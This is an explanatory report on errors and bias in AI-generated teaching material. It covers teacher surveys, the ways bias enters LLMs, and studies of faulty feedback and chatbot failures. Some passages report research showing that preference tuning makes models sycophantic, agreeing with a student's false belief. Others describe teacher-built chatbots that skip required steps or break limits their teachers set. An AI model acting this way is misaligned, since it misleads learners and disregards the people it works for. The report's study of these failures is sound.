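# Accuracy and Bias in AI-Generated Teaching Material, and Their Effects on Fairness in Classrooms

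## What do teachers generate with AI, and what would make it fair?

AI-generated teaching material is lesson content written by a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use LLMs, and so do many products that companies sell to schools. Teachers ask these systems for lesson plans, worksheets, explanations, quizzes, tests, comments on essays, marks, and plans for dealing with a student's behaviour. They also ask for "differentiated" texts, which are versions of one passage at different reading levels, so that a whole class can work on the same topic.

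AI-generated material reaches students in two ways. A teacher may request it, check it, edit it and hand it out, or a student may ask a chatbot directly, often at home, where nobody else sees the answer. A teacher who knows the subject and the class can catch a false date or a patronising comment before students see it, but a student working alone has to spot these problems while still learning the topic.

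Many students now use AI directly. The share of US middle school, high school and college students who use it for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% that December, according to RAND survey data in eSchool News' *AI for homework* (2026). In the *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026) from the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, 94% of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates said they used AI to help with assessed work. Schools supply only some of these tools. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), 21% of 545 US teachers said their school provided AI software for students, and 44% said it provided AI software for teachers.

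### How many teachers use it, and for what

In the United States, the share of teachers using AI has settled at about six in ten. The EdWeek Research Center found that 34% of teachers used AI in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025 (Langreo, 2026, *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why*). It then found that use held steady over the following year (Langreo, 2026, *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*). In October, Gallup found that 59% of educators had used AI tools in the previous year (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). Ipsos got 62% in the spring.

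British teachers report more AI use. A YouGov poll from June 2026 found that eight in ten use AI for work (Kenney, *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked', study suggests*). In February, the National Education Union's *State of education* survey found that 76% of teacher members in English state schools did, up from 53% a year earlier. The app Teacher Tapp, which polls thousands of teachers in England every day, found that only 12% had never used AI for schoolwork (Wespieser, 2026, *From novelty to normal*).

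These percentages vary widely between surveys. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, reported that 85% of teachers used AI in 2024–25, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). For the same school year, Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) found between 57% and 65%, depending on whether the school was suburban, urban or rural. A gap of at least 20 points in the same country and year must come from the samples or the wording of the questions. The surveys agree more closely on what teachers use AI for, as long as we account for which group of teachers each percentage is based on.

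| Survey | When and where | Use AI | Make materials with it | Mark or grade with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | April–May 2026, US | 62% | 69% of users | 15% of users |
| Kenney (YouGov) | June 2026, UK | 80% | 76% of users | 8% of users |
| National Education Union | February 2026, England | 76% | 61% of all teachers | 7% of all teachers |
| Wespieser (Teacher Tapp) | Nov–Dec 2025, England | 88% have tried it | 50% of users (quizzes) | 46% of users |

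The 46% figure for marking is an outlier. Wespieser notes that marking with AI "remains more limited in depth" and concludes that most use is outside marking and live teaching, so the lower figures seem to be the better guide to routine practice. Making materials is the main use of AI in every survey.

Teachers also use AI less often than the headline numbers suggest. In the Ipsos poll, 44% of teachers said they used it for planning and preparation on no days in a school week, and 8% said they used it on all five. Only 14% of Teacher Tapp's respondents had used it for their most recent lesson, nearly all of them for part of the plan. So most lessons were still not written by an LLM, at least in England in late 2025.

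Teachers already commonly use AI to adapt work to particular students, and this use raises the most serious questions of fairness. In the Ipsos poll, 40% of AI users had used it to create custom learning plans for students at different skill levels. English teachers told Teacher Tapp that they used it to adjust texts to different reading ages, to support pupils with special educational needs, and to help new arrivals who speak English as an additional language. In the YouGov poll, 13% of users had used it for special-needs paperwork, including contributions to education, health and care plans, the legal documents that set out what support a child in England must get. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants*, a risk assessment from a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, advises against this kind of use because such documents combine information gathered from many sources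 over a long time, and the tool has very little of it.

*Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Ash and Senseman, reports that only 18% of the 2,069 US public school teachers Gallup surveyed in February and March 2026 had received any formal guidance on AI from their administrators. On marking and feedback, 58% had received no guidance, formal or informal. Individual teachers mostly decide for themselves whether anyone checks an AI-generated comment before a student reads it.

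### How a teaching tool produces a worksheet

An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 empirical studies of LLMs in education, describes how the model takes all the text so far, gives more weight to the parts that matter most in context, and predicts the most probable next token. The model then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Chatbots usually choose among the likely tokens with a little randomness, so the same request can produce two different worksheets.

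A language model can write a sentence that is probable but false, because predicting text doesn't itself involve looking up facts, though many products now add a search step. The model also bases its predictions on everything the teacher types. This includes the grade level, which the teacher wants it to take into account, but also a student's name or a passing remark about the student's home.

Products for teachers handle this process through a form. MagicSchool, one of the largest AI platforms for US schools, offers more than 80 tools, among them a text rewriter, a quiz maker and an open-ended chatbot called Raina. Its Writing Feedback tool requires a description of the assignment, the student's grade level and the student's text, according to Martinez Claeys, Ribeiro and colleagues in *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using AI Tools Like MagicSchool*. The teacher can add a rubric and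 further instructions. The product combines these entries with instructions that the company wrote in advance and sends the whole prompt to a general-purpose model, without showing it to the teacher.

The models behind the forms are the same ones the public uses. According to *Analyzing Human-AI Interactions*, by Leiva, Ribeiro and colleagues, a rival platform called SchoolAI sent each request to whichever model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google suited the task. In October 2024, the month they studied, those were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and related models, all of which newer versions have since replaced. Testing a general chatbot therefore gives some indication of how a teaching product that runs on it will perform, but the company's hidden instructions can make the output better or worse. Wespieser found that most teachers in England use ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot instead of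 specialist products.

Teachers included a grade level in 98% of MagicSchool sessions with feedback and assessment tools. That figure covers only the top 5% of users, who had opened the platform on at least 52 separate days, so it may not hold for occasional users. Leiva and colleagues studied more than 150,000 prompts from some 4,400 SchoolAI teachers. Just over half asked the system to make something, such as a lesson on the French Revolution or an explanation of privatisation in 1990s Russia for tenth graders. Some asked it to modify a task for English learners or for students with an individualized education program (IEP), the US legal plan for a disabled student's schooling. About 15% made no request. In these, teachers were simply talking, sometimes about a child, as when one wrote of a student that there were "No behavior problems from her".

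### What can be unfair about it

Errors in AI-generated material can harm some students more than others, even when everyone gets the same worksheet. If a worksheet gives a false date, students with a well-read parent or a good textbook in a language they read easily have a second source to check it against, and other students do not. Errors also raise a question of fairness when the model makes more of them in some languages or subjects than in others.

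AI-generated teaching material can be accurate and still portray people badly or leave them out. If every engineer in a year's maths problems is a man and nobody uses a wheelchair, a teacher who checks each problem as it comes will find nothing to correct. The teacher would have to count across many lessons to see the pattern.

AI-generated feedback can treat students differently for the same work. For example, if a teacher submits two identical essays but describes the writers differently in the prompt, one might get detailed criticism and the other general praise. "Equal treatment" means that the same work gets the same response, whoever the student is. "Bias" means a systematic difference in how people are treated or portrayed that depends on their group rather than their work or needs.

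Finally, AI-generated material can help some students less even when every student gets the same thing. A chatbot that answers any question accurately is more useful to a student who knows what to ask. In the Ipsos poll, 3% of teachers said that the statement "AI helps students who are behind catch up with their peers" described their view very or extremely well, and 61% said it described their view not too well or not at all. Those are opinions about students' own use of AI. Finding out whether the gap between students widens would require measuring what they learn.

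These faults can occur separately, so a school that rules out one still knows little about the others. A fact-checker could find no errors in a set of worksheets whose word problems never include a girl, and a tool could treat every essay alike but give poor advice on all of them.

### Unequal material is not always unfair

Good teaching deliberately treats students differently. Before building an AI tool for lesson planning, Malik, Demszky and colleagues studied how teachers plan lessons, in work described by the Stanford Graduate School of Education. They found that teachers first evaluate their students' skill levels and then form a strategy based on them. A tool that ignored those skill levels would be a bad one.

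Suppose two fourteen-year-olds, Maya and Daniel, hand in the same paragraph on the causes of the French Revolution, and their teacher pastes each into a feedback tool. For Daniel, she adds that his last two essays listed causes without explaining how one led to another. His comment is mostly about linking causes, while Maya's is about using evidence. This breaks equal treatment, because the work was the same, but hardly any teacher would object to it. If the teacher instead adds only that Daniel is Black and Maya is white, Daniel's comment might be warmer and have fewer corrections. His race gives the tool no information about what he can do, so the difference comes from whatever tends to go with the word "Black" in the tool's predictions, and Daniel loses advice he could have used.

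In the first case the tool adapts to what a student has shown he knows, and in the second to who he is. The distinction is clear for race, which carries no information about whether a student can link causes in an essay. Other descriptions both identify a group and indicate what a student needs. "English learner" is one, but it indicates need only roughly, because it covers both a child who arrived last month and one who is nearly fluent. A reading score would be much more informative. Dyslexia can justify an audio version or extra time without further evidence about the student, but not easier science content.

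That last example suggests a second check, on what the tool changes. Extra support, such as a glossary or a worked first step, still gives the student a chance of reaching the same goal. A lower goal may suit a student for a week, but a student who gets the easier text every week falls further behind the class, even if each decision was based on a genuine test score. So fair adaptation requires evidence of need, but that evidence isn't always enough.

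Common Sense Media advises teachers to tell the AI tool about students' learning needs and challenges, because vague prompts produce generic material. This advice is sensible, but it could also lead to material based on a student's label instead of evidence about what that student needs.

### Audits with invented students

The standard way to test whether AI output differs by student group is an audit with invented students. Researchers choose one task, such as giving feedback on a particular essay, and write several student descriptions that are identical except for one detail. Because the output varies by chance, they run each version through the model many times and compare the average length, reading level, number of corrections, tone and mark. A consistent difference between versions must then come from the detail that changed.

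The detail can be explicit ("a Hispanic student") or a proxy that hints at group membership without stating it, such as a name or a way of writing. Delikoura and colleagues cite research in which prompts with male-associated names drew more confident or positive assessments than equivalent prompts with female-associated ones. A teacher could cause this without mentioning gender, by pasting in an essay with the student's name at the top.

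Audits are cheap and they isolate a cause, which a survey of real classrooms can seldom do. However, they measure the risk of harm rather than harm itself, because the invented student never reads the feedback and no teacher edits it first. The student descriptions in audits may also differ from what teachers type. The scheme Leiva and colleagues used to sort real prompts gives English learners, IEPs, behaviour needs and low-resource settings as examples of student context, but not race. An audit that changes only a name is probably closer to practice than one that states a student's race.

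If the researchers changed the student's race, the model should give both versions the same feedback, and any consistent difference needs explaining. But if the detail they changed was "reads two years below grade level", the feedback should differ.

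## How do errors and bias get into generated material?

Errors and bias can enter generated material at each stage of its making, and some stages magnify what earlier ones put in. In pretraining, developers collect text and train a model to predict it. They then tune the model towards answers that people rate highly. A company may build a teaching tool on the model and add its own instructions. Finally, a teacher types a request, and somebody uses the result. An audit with invented students can show that a name changed the feedback on an essay, but not how the name came to matter.

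Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, sorted harms by the stage at which they arise. They wrote about machine learning in general, before today's chatbots, and argued that the term "biased data" covers too many problems to help anyone fix one. In their hypothetical example, an engineer's smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, and it improves when she adds photographs of women. Her colleague's system scores women lower as job candidates, but adding more women to his data changes nothing, because the system learned from people's ratings and more ratings of the same kind carry the same prejudice.

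### The text that goes in

Delikoura and colleagues note that the training text includes textbooks, essays, online forums and academic websites. This text doesn't cover the world evenly. Suresh and Guttag use the term "representation bias" for data that contains too few examples from some group or place. Their evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to train image classifiers. About 45% of the photographs came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China, and a classifier trained on them was worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from India or Pakistan. A proportional sample wouldn't fix this, since a group that makes up 5% of the population would still account for only 5% of the examples.

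The same reasoning applies to languages. *Large Language Models and OpenLogos*, an education paper, names Macedonian as a language in which models do worse than in English or German, though it doesn't measure the gap. A teacher in Skopje who asks in Macedonian for a worksheet on the Ilinden uprising of 1903 is affected twice, because there is less text in the language and less about the event. Collecting more text doesn't guarantee a better balance. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cites the argument that web participation, data collection and filtering all favour views that are already dominant.

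Accurate text can also teach a model something a school doesn't want. In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. If 5% of the chief executives in a year's worksheets were women, the worksheets would match that figure, but many teachers would still object. Suresh and Guttag call this "historical bias". More data can't settle this, because somebody has to decide what the worksheets should look like.

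### What a model learns from it

In pretraining, a model predicts the next token of a real passage, and the training software adjusts the model to make the correct token more likely. Words that often appear together in the training text therefore tend to appear together in what the model writes. The model learns grammar this way, and it seems to learn stereotypes this way too.

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured stereotype bias in more than 780 saved copies of open models, taken at different points in training. They used pairs of sentences that differed by a word, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". A model's bias score is the share of pairs in which it favours the stereotype, so 50% means no bias. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the bias appeared within the first 7% of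 pretraining, at about the time the model acquired basic language ability, and changed little during all later tuning. The bias was also stronger for pairs whose stereotyped words occurred together more often in the training text.

That last result is a correlation, but the researchers also compared 25 models that differed only in their training text. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender score closer to 50% on both tests, but it raised the race score on one test and lowered it on the other. So the choice of text does change bias, though in ways a developer can't easily predict. All these models are small by current standards. Outsiders can't repeat the work on the largest models from companies such as OpenAI, because the companies don't publish the training text or the intermediate copies of those models.

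When a teacher's prompt leaves out a detail, the model fills it in with what was common in its training data. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) used prompts that left out characters' identities, such as a request for a story about a star student who helps a struggling classmate. *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (2024) reports that "Maria" was the low performer about 93% of the time across 13,346 generated stories. Claude 2, one of the models involved, is several generations old, so the figure illustrates how this bias arises better than it describes today's tools.

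### Why fluent sentences can be false

False statements, or hallucinations, have a related cause. A language model gives some probability to every sentence it could write, so it can be used as a crude test of truth that accepts a sentence as valid if its probability is above a cut-off. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that the rate of errors in what a pretrained model writes is at least roughly twice the rate at which this test misjudges sentences, so a model that often fails the test must also write false sentences.

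Language models make the most errors on facts that follow no pattern. A person's birthday could be any of 365 days, and nothing else about the person helps predict it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no mistakes. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the training text.

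Many texts mention the storming of the Bastille, as they do capital cities, but few record the year a particular village school first admitted girls, which is more like a birthday. The theory therefore predicts more errors in local history, in the history of small minorities and in subjects that few people write about in a given language. This is an inference from a mathematical result about a simplified setting, and only checks of real output can show how large the difference is. Models also produce what Delikoura and colleagues call "amalgamated" hallucinations, which merge several facts into one wrong claim, as when a worksheet gives one treaty the date of another.

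Later training removes many of these errors, but the usual scoring hinders this by rewarding guesses. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by saying it doesn't know. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini but got over three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

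Kalai and colleagues then tested a safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and gave an answer only if the two agreed. Errors fell in all four, but so did the number of correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. In Suresh and Guttag's framework, judging the safeguard this way is "evaluation bias", which includes measuring a system in a way that doesn't suit its use. Accuracy alone doesn't suit worksheets, because a confident wrong date does a class much more harm than a blank.

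Sources disagree about how much hallucination better scoring could prevent. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that every LLM will hallucinate on some possible inputs. Kalai and colleagues treat hallucination mainly as a problem of incentives. The two positions are compatible, since a model could always make mistakes on some inputs and still make far fewer than it does now.

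### What raters reward

After pretraining, developers usually ask people to compare pairs of answers. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then tune the LLM towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This process uses people's ratings as a measure of quality, and Suresh and Guttag call a gap between the two "measurement bias".

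Raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so a plausible invention can be rated higher than an honest "I'm not sure". The raters can also be a narrow group. *Large Language Models* reports that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned on human ratings, used about 40 mostly English-speaking raters and almost entirely English data. The tuning made the model follow instructions better but brought no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

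Raters also tend to like agreement, which leads to sycophancy, an LLM's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) models tuning as multiplying the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. In this model, if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones, even mild tuning makes agreement more common.

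Suppose a student writes, "I think summer is hot because the Earth is closer to the Sun", and the reward used in tuning doubles the odds that the model agrees. A model that agreed 30% of the time before tuning would then agree about 46% of the time, while one that agreed 2% of the time would rise to only about 4%. The formula therefore implies that tuning increases false agreement most where the model's answers were already inconsistent. If thin data makes answers inconsistent, students working on thinly covered topics would get both more errors and more false agreement, but this is an inference that the formula does not establish.

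Shapira and colleagues also tested the idea by adding a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions. They used publicly available reward models to score 64 answers to each question that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then generated several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less common on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although companies' own reward models may behave differently.

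### How choosing words can magnify a default

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each word. At temperature 1, it picks each word with the probability the model assigns it. Below 1, it favours likelier words more strongly. If one word is *p* times as likely as another, then at temperature *T* the software picks it *p* to the power 1/*T* times as often (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026, *Who Gets Unmasked?*).

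Suppose 70% of the plausible ways to continue a story include a scientist from one group and 30% include one from another. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares these shares to get 0.49 and 0.09, then rescales them to about 84.5% and 15.5%. In a hundred stories, the second group would have about fifteen scientists instead of thirty. If the software always chose the most likely option, the second group would have none.

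This is only an illustration, because real models choose token by token, and the effect can also be reversed. A low temperature favours the most likely single word, which may not belong to the most likely group. Suppose the 70% is spread evenly over seven names and the whole 30% falls on "Maria". At temperature 0.5, Maria's share rises to about 56%, and if the software always picks the most likely name, every scientist is called Maria.

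Temperature had a small effect in Che and colleagues' test. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, write stories about people in 60 occupations. The main character was a woman in 78.6% of stories at temperature 1 and in 81.7% when the software always chose the most likely token. These are averages across occupations, so larger shifts towards men in some jobs and towards women in others could partly cancel out. Teachers rarely see the temperature setting in a chatbot. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025), a study of gender bias in essay feedback, left temperature at each model's default to match how teachers use the models.

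Tuning may narrow the output more than temperature does. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for one of two answers, with a 70% chance of the first and 30% of the second. At temperature 1 it gave the first answer in all 200 tries, though it described the split correctly when asked to do so in a single reply. In OLMo 2, which has a public version from each stage, the output moved further from the requested split with every round of tuning. The experiment used abstract options, but if word problems work the same way, a teacher who requests thirty of them one at a time could get the same kind of person thirty times.

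Researchers disagree about which stage of tuning narrows the output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which training on example answers kept the output varied and tuning on preferences then narrowed it. Jang and colleagues found some narrowing already at the example-answer stage, and also in a Mistral model whose published training included no human-feedback stage. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that output could become too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and the data. It does give one reason to suspect the ratings, because raters tend to favour conventional answers even when the alternatives are equally correct.

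### What the tool maker adds

A teaching tool's model gives its hidden instructions, called the system prompt, priority over what the teacher types. If the company has written "You help American teachers", a teacher in Nairobi may get word problems in dollars and never learn why. Suresh and Guttag call forcing one model onto populations with different needs "aggregation bias".

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether bias depends on where a prompt mentions the user's identity. Six commercial models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, described various groups to users from each of 50 groups. In every model except GPT-4o mini, the descriptions varied more with the user's identity when the system prompt stated it than when the user did. All six models have since been replaced.

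The two conditions differed in more than position, though. The system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message didn't. Part of the difference in results may therefore come from that instruction, which a well-meaning company might write. With that instruction and the user described as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered a question about organ transplants in imitation slang. A tutoring app that stored each student's ethnicity and asked the model to "personalise" its replies could do the same in a biology lesson.

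### What the teacher types

A teacher who sees "Sofía Hernández" at the top of an essay can decide that the name is irrelevant to the argument, but an LLM has no separate step for doing so. Any detail in the prompt can affect the output unless training has left it with almost no weight. Pretraining tends to give names weight, because in ordinary text a name helps predict what comes next, such as a place, a language or a job.

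Sparks (2026), in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race*, gives a similar explanation for a Stanford experiment in which identical essays drew different feedback when the description of the writer changed. The experiment established the effect but didn't test the explanation. In a related study, Neumann and colleagues asked models to rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, some of them about educational opportunities, where the user's identity should make no difference. Mentioning it changed the rankings. Some of that change may have nothing to do with identity, since any extra sentence might shift a ranking a little.

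Deleting a student's race from the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the student's writing can act as a proxy for it. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, published in 2024, compared text in African American English with text in standard American English. Every model tested was more likely to assign low-prestige jobs to speakers of African American English. Models tuned on human feedback showed less open prejudice but more hidden prejudice, which suggests that tuning had changed what they wrote about Black people more than what they inferred from dialect. The study shows that dialect can affect models' decisions, but those were hypothetical decisions about jobs and crimes, so it doesn't show that dialect changes the marks or comments a student receives.

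Researchers still largely infer the ultimate source of such patterns. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) found that four models adjusted the difficulty of their explanations to invented students' backgrounds in similar ways, and concluded that training practices common to the field are probably the cause. That is plausible, but they compared finished models and didn't vary the training.

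A teacher can at least control what goes into the prompt. One fifth-grade teacher in Texas told Sparks that she leaves out background and describes the skill instead, such as that a student usually writes one to three sentences and should work towards four or five. The model will also give weight to that detail, and feedback ought to depend on it.

### What people do with the output

Suresh and Guttag's last category, "deployment bias", covers harm from using or interpreting a system's output inappropriately. Their example is a judge who interprets a risk score differently than its designers intended. In a school, a teacher might ask an AI for an easier version of a text to get a student through one difficult lesson, and a colleague who later finds it in the student's folder might take it as a measure of his reading ability.

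They also point out that decisions based on a model change the data that people collect next. This implies a feedback loop in schools, which researchers could confirm only by following real students over time. For example, a tool might infer from a boy's background that he needs simpler work. He does that work, and his teacher's next prompt accurately describes him as a student who has done only simple work.

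## How often is generated teaching material wrong?

Generated teaching material has no single error rate. Human tutors who checked messages drafted for students by LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching, found factual errors in 0.1% of them. When GPT-4 commented on a practice exam in Munich, about 7% of its comments contained an error. Chatbots set up by college teachers gave incorrect content in 10% of conversations and skipped a step the teacher had asked for in 54%. The studies differed in task, model and supervision, and each used its own definition of error.

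### When the model already has the answers

*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) reports on a 38-task mock exam that 70 students took in January 2024 in an introductory statistics course at LMU Munich. A platform called StudyLabs sent GPT-4 each task with the lecturers' solution, the scoring guidelines and the student's answer, and GPT-4 wrote a comment for the student. A researcher who marks the course's real exam read all 2,389 comments, and a colleague checked the flagged errors. They defined errors broadly, including anything likely to confuse a first-semester student, and found at least one in 167 comments. Only 13 tasks had no errors in their comments.

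Two tasks accounted for 64 of the 167 faulty comments. One was to find quartiles, the values that mark off the lowest and highest quarters of a set of numbers. The numbers were in a table introduced in the previous task, but in nearly half its comments on this task GPT-4 used information from the start of the exercise instead. The other task involved a variable that recorded only whether a household had children (1 for yes, 0 for no), and GPT-4 often explained it as the number of children.

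Repeated errors like these are fairly easy to catch by sampling. A lecturer who read five randomly chosen comments on the quartile task would have had about a 97% chance of seeing the mistake, but about a 7% chance of seeing an error that affected only one student in 70.

About 11% of GPT-4's comments on wrong answers were faulty, compared with fewer than 3% of its comments on right answers, so students who struggled with the exam read more faulty comments than those who did well.

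The model was GPT-4-0613, which is several generations old. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ippisch, Herklotz and colleagues (2025) had the newer GPT-4o comment on answers from the following year's mock exam. They scored which kinds of advice the comments contained but not whether the comments were true, so their results don't show whether the error rate fell.

### Errors that students can spot, and errors they can't

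Some of the faults in Munich were obvious. Ten students correctly wrote that people spend 0.3021 euros more on holidays for each extra euro of income, but GPT-4's feedback gave 30 cents as the right answer. A few comments on a table of dog and cat owners mentioned birds and fish, and others included English words in German sentences. Herklotz and colleagues expect most students to notice such mistakes, but to lose some time and be annoyed.

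Other comments were wrong in ways a beginner could hardly detect. Fourteen showed the quick formula for chi-squared, a measure of association between two variables, while explaining the steps of a different, longer method. Eight gave misleading explanations of ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, such as school grades. These explanations read as smoothly as the correct ones. In an end-of-course survey, 93% of respondents rated the comments rather or very useful, but students who can't recognise a wrong explanation may well find it useful too.

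Ippisch and colleagues cite earlier research showing that students find it especially hard to detect feedback that marks a wrong answer as correct. Unlike a correct answer marked wrong, a mistake marked correct gives the student no reason to go back and check.

The errors that become public tend to be obvious. In August 2026, a middle school in Louisville, Kentucky, gave students a planner with a map on which Kentucky was "Venecky", Alabama was "Alatome" and South Carolina was "Sorth Cuanto". Smith (2026) reported in *Welcome to Venecky?* that the planner also misidentified planets and had a nonsensical periodic table. Schanie reported in *New records show Farnsley Middle School designed seemingly AI-generated agenda* that the school had designed the planner itself and was one of only three in the district to print its own.

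The word "seemingly" in Schanie's headline is an important qualification, because the records showed who designed the planner but not which software they used. Garbled lettering like this is typical of image generators, which produce pictures from written descriptions. Anyone who had read the map before it was printed would have seen the problem, so this was mainly a failure of checking. A worksheet that put a treaty in the wrong year would probably never make the news, so reported cases are weak evidence of how common errors are.

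### Chatbots that teachers set up

*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 900 conversations with 35 chatbots that college teachers had built on Playlab, a non-profit platform where teachers write a chatbot's instructions in ordinary language and share a link to it. The conversations took place between February 2025 and July 2026, and the users were all adults, mostly students. When the researchers exported the data, 30 of the chatbots ran on Claude models and five on GPT models. Across the wider collection, these were nearly all Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, though the older conversations probably ran on earlier versions.

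The researchers had each teacher's instructions, so they could check whether a chatbot had followed them as well as whether its statements were true. They listed 29 kinds of failure. The most common was skipping a step, which happened in 53.8% of conversations. For example, a teacher might tell a chatbot to ask for the student's own attempt before explaining anything, and the chatbot might explain straight away. Even if the explanation were accurate, the teacher would have good reason to call it a failure. Incorrect content appeared in 10.1% of conversations.

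That 10.1% is a share of conversations, so it isn't directly comparable with the 7% from Munich. The median conversation had seven messages, perhaps three or four of them from the chatbot. If a chatbot got 3% of its replies wrong, and the errors were independent, about a tenth of conversations of that length would contain an error.

The averages also hide large differences between chatbots, and five chatbots accounted for 56% of the conversations. One chatbot gave away the answer too early in about 54% of its 113 conversations. These made up roughly four in five of all such cases in the study.

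Two of the researchers labelled 45 conversations by hand and agreed on a final set of labels. An LLM, GPT-5.6 Sol, then labelled the rest. Its labels for the 45 agreed well with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.85 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But that score combines all 29 kinds of failure, and if a tenth of conversations contain incorrect content, only four or five of the 45 would have included any. An LLM might also miss errors that it would make itself. The figure for skipped steps therefore seems more reliable than the figure for incorrect content.

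### Adding a wrapper to the chatbots

Liu and colleagues then tried to fix the most common failures with a wrapper, a set of extra instructions that surrounds the teacher's prompt without changing it. Before a conversation starts, the model reads the teacher's prompt and lists what the teacher expects the student to do. The chatbot then introduces itself. Each time it replies, it receives that list again, along with six instructions that each target one kind of failure.

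The researchers recruited 200 US college students online and randomly assigned each to the original or wrapped version of one of ten chatbots. Each student acted as the chatbot's intended user for at least three minutes. The same LLM judge labelled the results. The trial figures below give each chatbot equal weight.

| Failure | 900 real conversations | Trial, original chatbot | Trial, with wrapper |
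|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required step | 53.8% | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Gave too much information at once | 27.1% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Asked too many questions at once | 21.1% | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Broke a limit the teacher had set | 16.6% | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Incorrect content | 10.1% | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| Didn't explain its role | 33.4% | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| Gave the answer too early | 8.6% | 6.0% | 9.8% |

With the wrapper, conversations with incorrect content fell from about ten in 100 to two in 100. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 2.6 to 14.1 percentage points. The wrapper gave the model no new facts, but instructed it to base claims on the available evidence and check its reasoning. Skipped steps were harder to reduce, and nearly a third of conversations with the wrapper still had one.

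Giving the answer too early was the only failure in the table that became more common. Liu and colleagues suggest that a chatbot told to ask fewer questions and offer less step-by-step help tends to give the solution sooner. That is plausible, but the increase was about four conversations and could be due to chance.

The trial shows that instructions alone can remove many of the failures the judge checked for. However, the participants were paid to play a role, the median task took eight minutes, and the researchers measured failures rather than learning.

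### Correct, but wrong for the lesson

Material can also be unsuitable for a lesson when everything in it is true. Aniefuna's *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* describes a teacher who asked a chatbot to liven up a lesson on circles, radius and diameter. It suggested Minecraft, a video game whose world is made of square blocks. Many students do like Minecraft, but it didn't suit the topic. Aniefuna calls the suggestion a hallucination, although the chatbot hadn't stated anything false.

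*Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?* (Walkington, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven US teachers who used GPT-4o to rewrite 143 seventh-grade maths problems around their students' interests. Each problem took about four minutes and four prompts, and most of the prompts were requests to change a first draft. Of 415 follow-up prompts, 92 were about whether numbers or quantities were realistic, 64 were about whether the situation was realistic, and 16 were about the difficulty or clarity of the maths.

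One teacher had to point out that nobody can have half a coin. GPT-4o turned a problem about a plane into one about a car, so another teacher asked for the driver to obey the speed limit. In a third problem, the seventh graders' shopping included curtain rods. Teachers used nine prompts to remove content they considered inappropriate or biased, such as a problem that tracked a person's weight.

These counts are not error rates, because a teacher could send several prompts about one problem and some changes may have reflected taste. The teachers may also have been more careful than usual, since they had two hours of training and worked with researchers watching. Their students noticed far less. Out of 446 responses to a question about inaccuracies in the problems, only five objected to the numbers. Education Week (2026) reports that AI often struggles to write questions that match how people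 use maths in the real world.

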